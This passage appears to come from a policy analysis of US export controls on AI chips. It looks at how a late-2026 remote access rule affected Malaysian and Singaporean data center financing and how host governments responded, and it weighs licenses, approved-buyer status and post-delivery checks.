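TechSpot gives the example of Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company that planned to rent advanced computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. Two sources said the disruption had led some bankers to stop issuing about $500 million in credit for the project. That is a serious loss for Aolani, but an intended effect of the policy, because BIS wrote the remote access rule to control large rentals to Chinese companies.

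The halt is harder to justify for a hospital or bank in Malaysia with no Chinese customers. The buyer loses time because its supplier doesn't know how to apply for a license. BIS could shorten the delay by publishing clear instructions and deciding simple cases quickly, without making it easier to smuggle chips.

### Malaysian data center financing

Malaysia had a lot of investment to lose. Data centers and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), or 35.2 percent, of the investment its authorities approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa.

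Banking executives told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stalled, and they expected delays of up to six months. They spoke no later than November 13, three days before Washington announced the rule, so the rule can't have caused those delays. The Megaspeed scandal had made lenders nervous, and they expected new controls. One investment banker said that "no lender will touch you" once the United States opens an investigation.

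Share prices also fell. YTL Power, whose group is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value in the week of November 10, as investors tried to work out its exposure to Megaspeed. On November 17, the day after the rule's announcement, the data center contractor MN Holdings fell as much as 19.35 percent during trading, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). These declines reflect investors' fears and may not match their eventual losses.

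Investment approvals had already slowed. Malaysia approved 95.8 billion ringgit of data center investment in the first half of 2026, which leaves

123.5 − 95.8 = 27.7 billion ringgit

for the third quarter, compared with an average of 47.9 billion in each of the first two. A few big projects can move these figures a good deal, but they make it hard to blame a weak fourth quarter entirely on the rule.

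The most pessimistic forecast comes from an anonymous source in Shanghai who once managed a Malaysian data center project and told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". But the source added that operators often reserve far more electricity than they need, because locking in the price can be worth more than the penalty for leaving some of it unused. Malaysia's 117 approved projects have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, nearly 17 times the 1,400 megawatts of data center capacity that Teoh reports. Even without the rule, companies would probably never have built enough data centers to use all of that electricity.

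How much tight controls hurt a data center depends on its customers. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of Southeast Asian capacity at 32 to 63 percent, a range too wide to be much use to lenders. A property consultant in Johor, the center of Malaysia's boom, told Mustaffa that money had not left the market but had become "more selective", and that projects that relied heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. Thailand's central bank expected only a limited impact, subject to conditions (Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs*, 2026).

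The early evidence therefore supports the claim that tight controls delay legitimate projects, but not the most alarming estimates of the damage.

### How the host governments responded

Partners may resent being treated as suspects and cooperate less. Emirati officials resented their country's placement in Country Group D:4, and an unwilling government can make inspections slow and useless.

So far, Malaysia and Singapore have mostly cooperated. Johari told data centers to comply and said the rules would give investors "clear direction". He also wanted proof before acting against anyone, and said Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports.

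Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was firmer. He promised to enforce export laws to protect Malaysia's 233 billion ringgit semiconductor trade with the United States, but according to The News International, he would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia. His position reflects Malaysia's interest in investment from both countries. The United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, at about 60 billion ringgit, and China invested around 38 billion.

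Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government doesn't enforce other countries' export controls but will act against companies that use Singapore to get around them. He offered to help with American checks on companies there. Singapore mainly asked for "trusted access" to American chips for legitimate businesses (Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). On November 17, its digital minister met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for that access.

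These responses give little support to the prediction that pressure makes partners uncooperative. But a few weeks is too short to judge, and a government that feels mistreated may show it later, for example by choosing Huawei for its next project.

### One country eased, five tightened

BIS justified easing controls on the UAE in July 2026 mainly by the country's value as an ally, but it justified tightening controls on five other countries that November by the risk of diversion.

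Critics, including Elizabeth Warren, suspect that money and favors influenced the decision on the UAE. A less damaging explanation is that Washington had learned more about smuggling through Southeast Asia. This explains the treatment of Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand better than the treatment of Brazil and Indonesia.

Supporters of tight controls on transit states argue that chips are hard to track after export, and that companies in those states can resell them to Chinese buyers or give those buyers remote access. Critics argue that strict limits reduce American chip sales and may push countries such as the United Arab Emirates toward Chinese suppliers.

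US policies toward the UAE and Malaysia are more similar than they look. In both countries, American cloud companies can get chips without individual licenses, but unknown local dealers need them. The clearest difference is that a large Emirati company can apply to become an approved buyer, while a large Malaysian operator still needs a license even if it has a clean record.

A consistent policy would offer both companies approval on the same terms, based on their ownership, customers and willingness to accept audits. The "trusted access" that Singapore wants could become such an arrangement. BIS could reasonably ask more of a company in a country with many smuggling cases, but it would need to publish its requirements so that a Malaysian company, for example, could tell whether approval depends on its security or its political connections.

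### Selling H200s to China

Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to export H200s to China case by case. It seems odd to restrict sales to Malaysia because chips might reach China while considering sales to China itself.

The official answer is that lawful sales come with limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the conditions would keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Besides capping shipments at half of the product's American sales, it requires:

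- evidence that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American customers
- tests by an independent laboratory in the United States to confirm the chips' performance
- a list of remote users who are located in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are

The policy also covers only chips with a TPP below 21,000, which includes the H200 (about 15,800) but not the B200 (36,000). Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells such as the B200. Selling older chips openly in limited numbers while trying to keep out the newest is at least a coherent strategy.

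Huang goes further, arguing on commercial grounds that the United States should keep selling to Chinese companies so that they stay dependent on American technology. Their continued reliance on Nvidia for training suggests that the dependence is real. But Beijing is promoting Chinese chips anyway, and the dependence gives Washington leverage only if it is willing to stop the sales. Meanwhile, the chips help Chinese developers compete.

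The main criticism is that approved chip sales to China could outweigh what tight controls on transit states prevent. The Institute for Progress projected that unrestricted H200 sales could nearly eliminate the American lead. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 chips for Chinese companies, nearly twice Epoch's median estimate of the number smuggled in two years. If Nvidia and AMD delivered all of them, they could add more to China's computing power than tight controls on Malaysia could take away. Grunewald estimates that few H200s had reached mainland China by November, so the conflict between the sales and the controls is still mostly potential.

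The rules can also be stricter when a Chinese company puts its chips abroad than when it puts them in China. If the company orders 1,000 H200s from the United States for a data center in Shanghai, BIS reviews the application case by case, but it applies a presumption of denial if the same chips are for a subsidiary's data center in Johor. Yet the chips in Johor would be easier to inspect, because Malaysian officials could enter the building.

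BIS may have wanted to keep sales to Chinese companies in a single channel, where it can test the chips and count them against the cap. That would be a reason to count chips sold to their foreign subsidiaries against the same cap, but not a reason to favor sales to Shanghai over sales to Johor.

### Licenses, approved buyers and checks

The United States can require a license for every buyer in a country, approve named buyers in advance, or check chips after delivery.

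| Option | Best use | Main weakness | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| License for a whole country | Unknown dealers and new companies | Gives no information after delivery | All buyers except exempt ones, and BIS staff |
| Approval of named buyers | A few large operators with known owners | Depends on choosing well and enforcing the terms | Mainly the approved companies |
| Checks after delivery | Finding missing chips and unreported users | Can't stop the first bad sale | Inspectors, chip makers and operators |

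A country license is the best of the three at stopping a smuggler from buying chips through a new company, but it is a slow and expensive way to deal with a company that BIS has already examined ten times.

Named approval solves that problem only if the terms remain enforceable. Chavez reports that under Microsoft's agreement with G42, a joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. But the agreement appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates. The much larger Stargate UAE campus had no equivalent agreement in October 2025.

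Of the three, only checks can show whether a buyer kept its promises. They could also make the other two less arbitrary. For example, BIS could move a Malaysian operator from individual licenses to approved status after it passed several checks, and revoke that status from an Emirati company that failed one.

Singapore would be a good place to try this. It has relatively few AI chips in use, and its government has already hosted an American inspection and offered to help with more. BIS could start with a handful of Singaporean data centers, counting their chips and auditing their largest customers. It could then waive the individual license requirement for a year for the data centers that pass.
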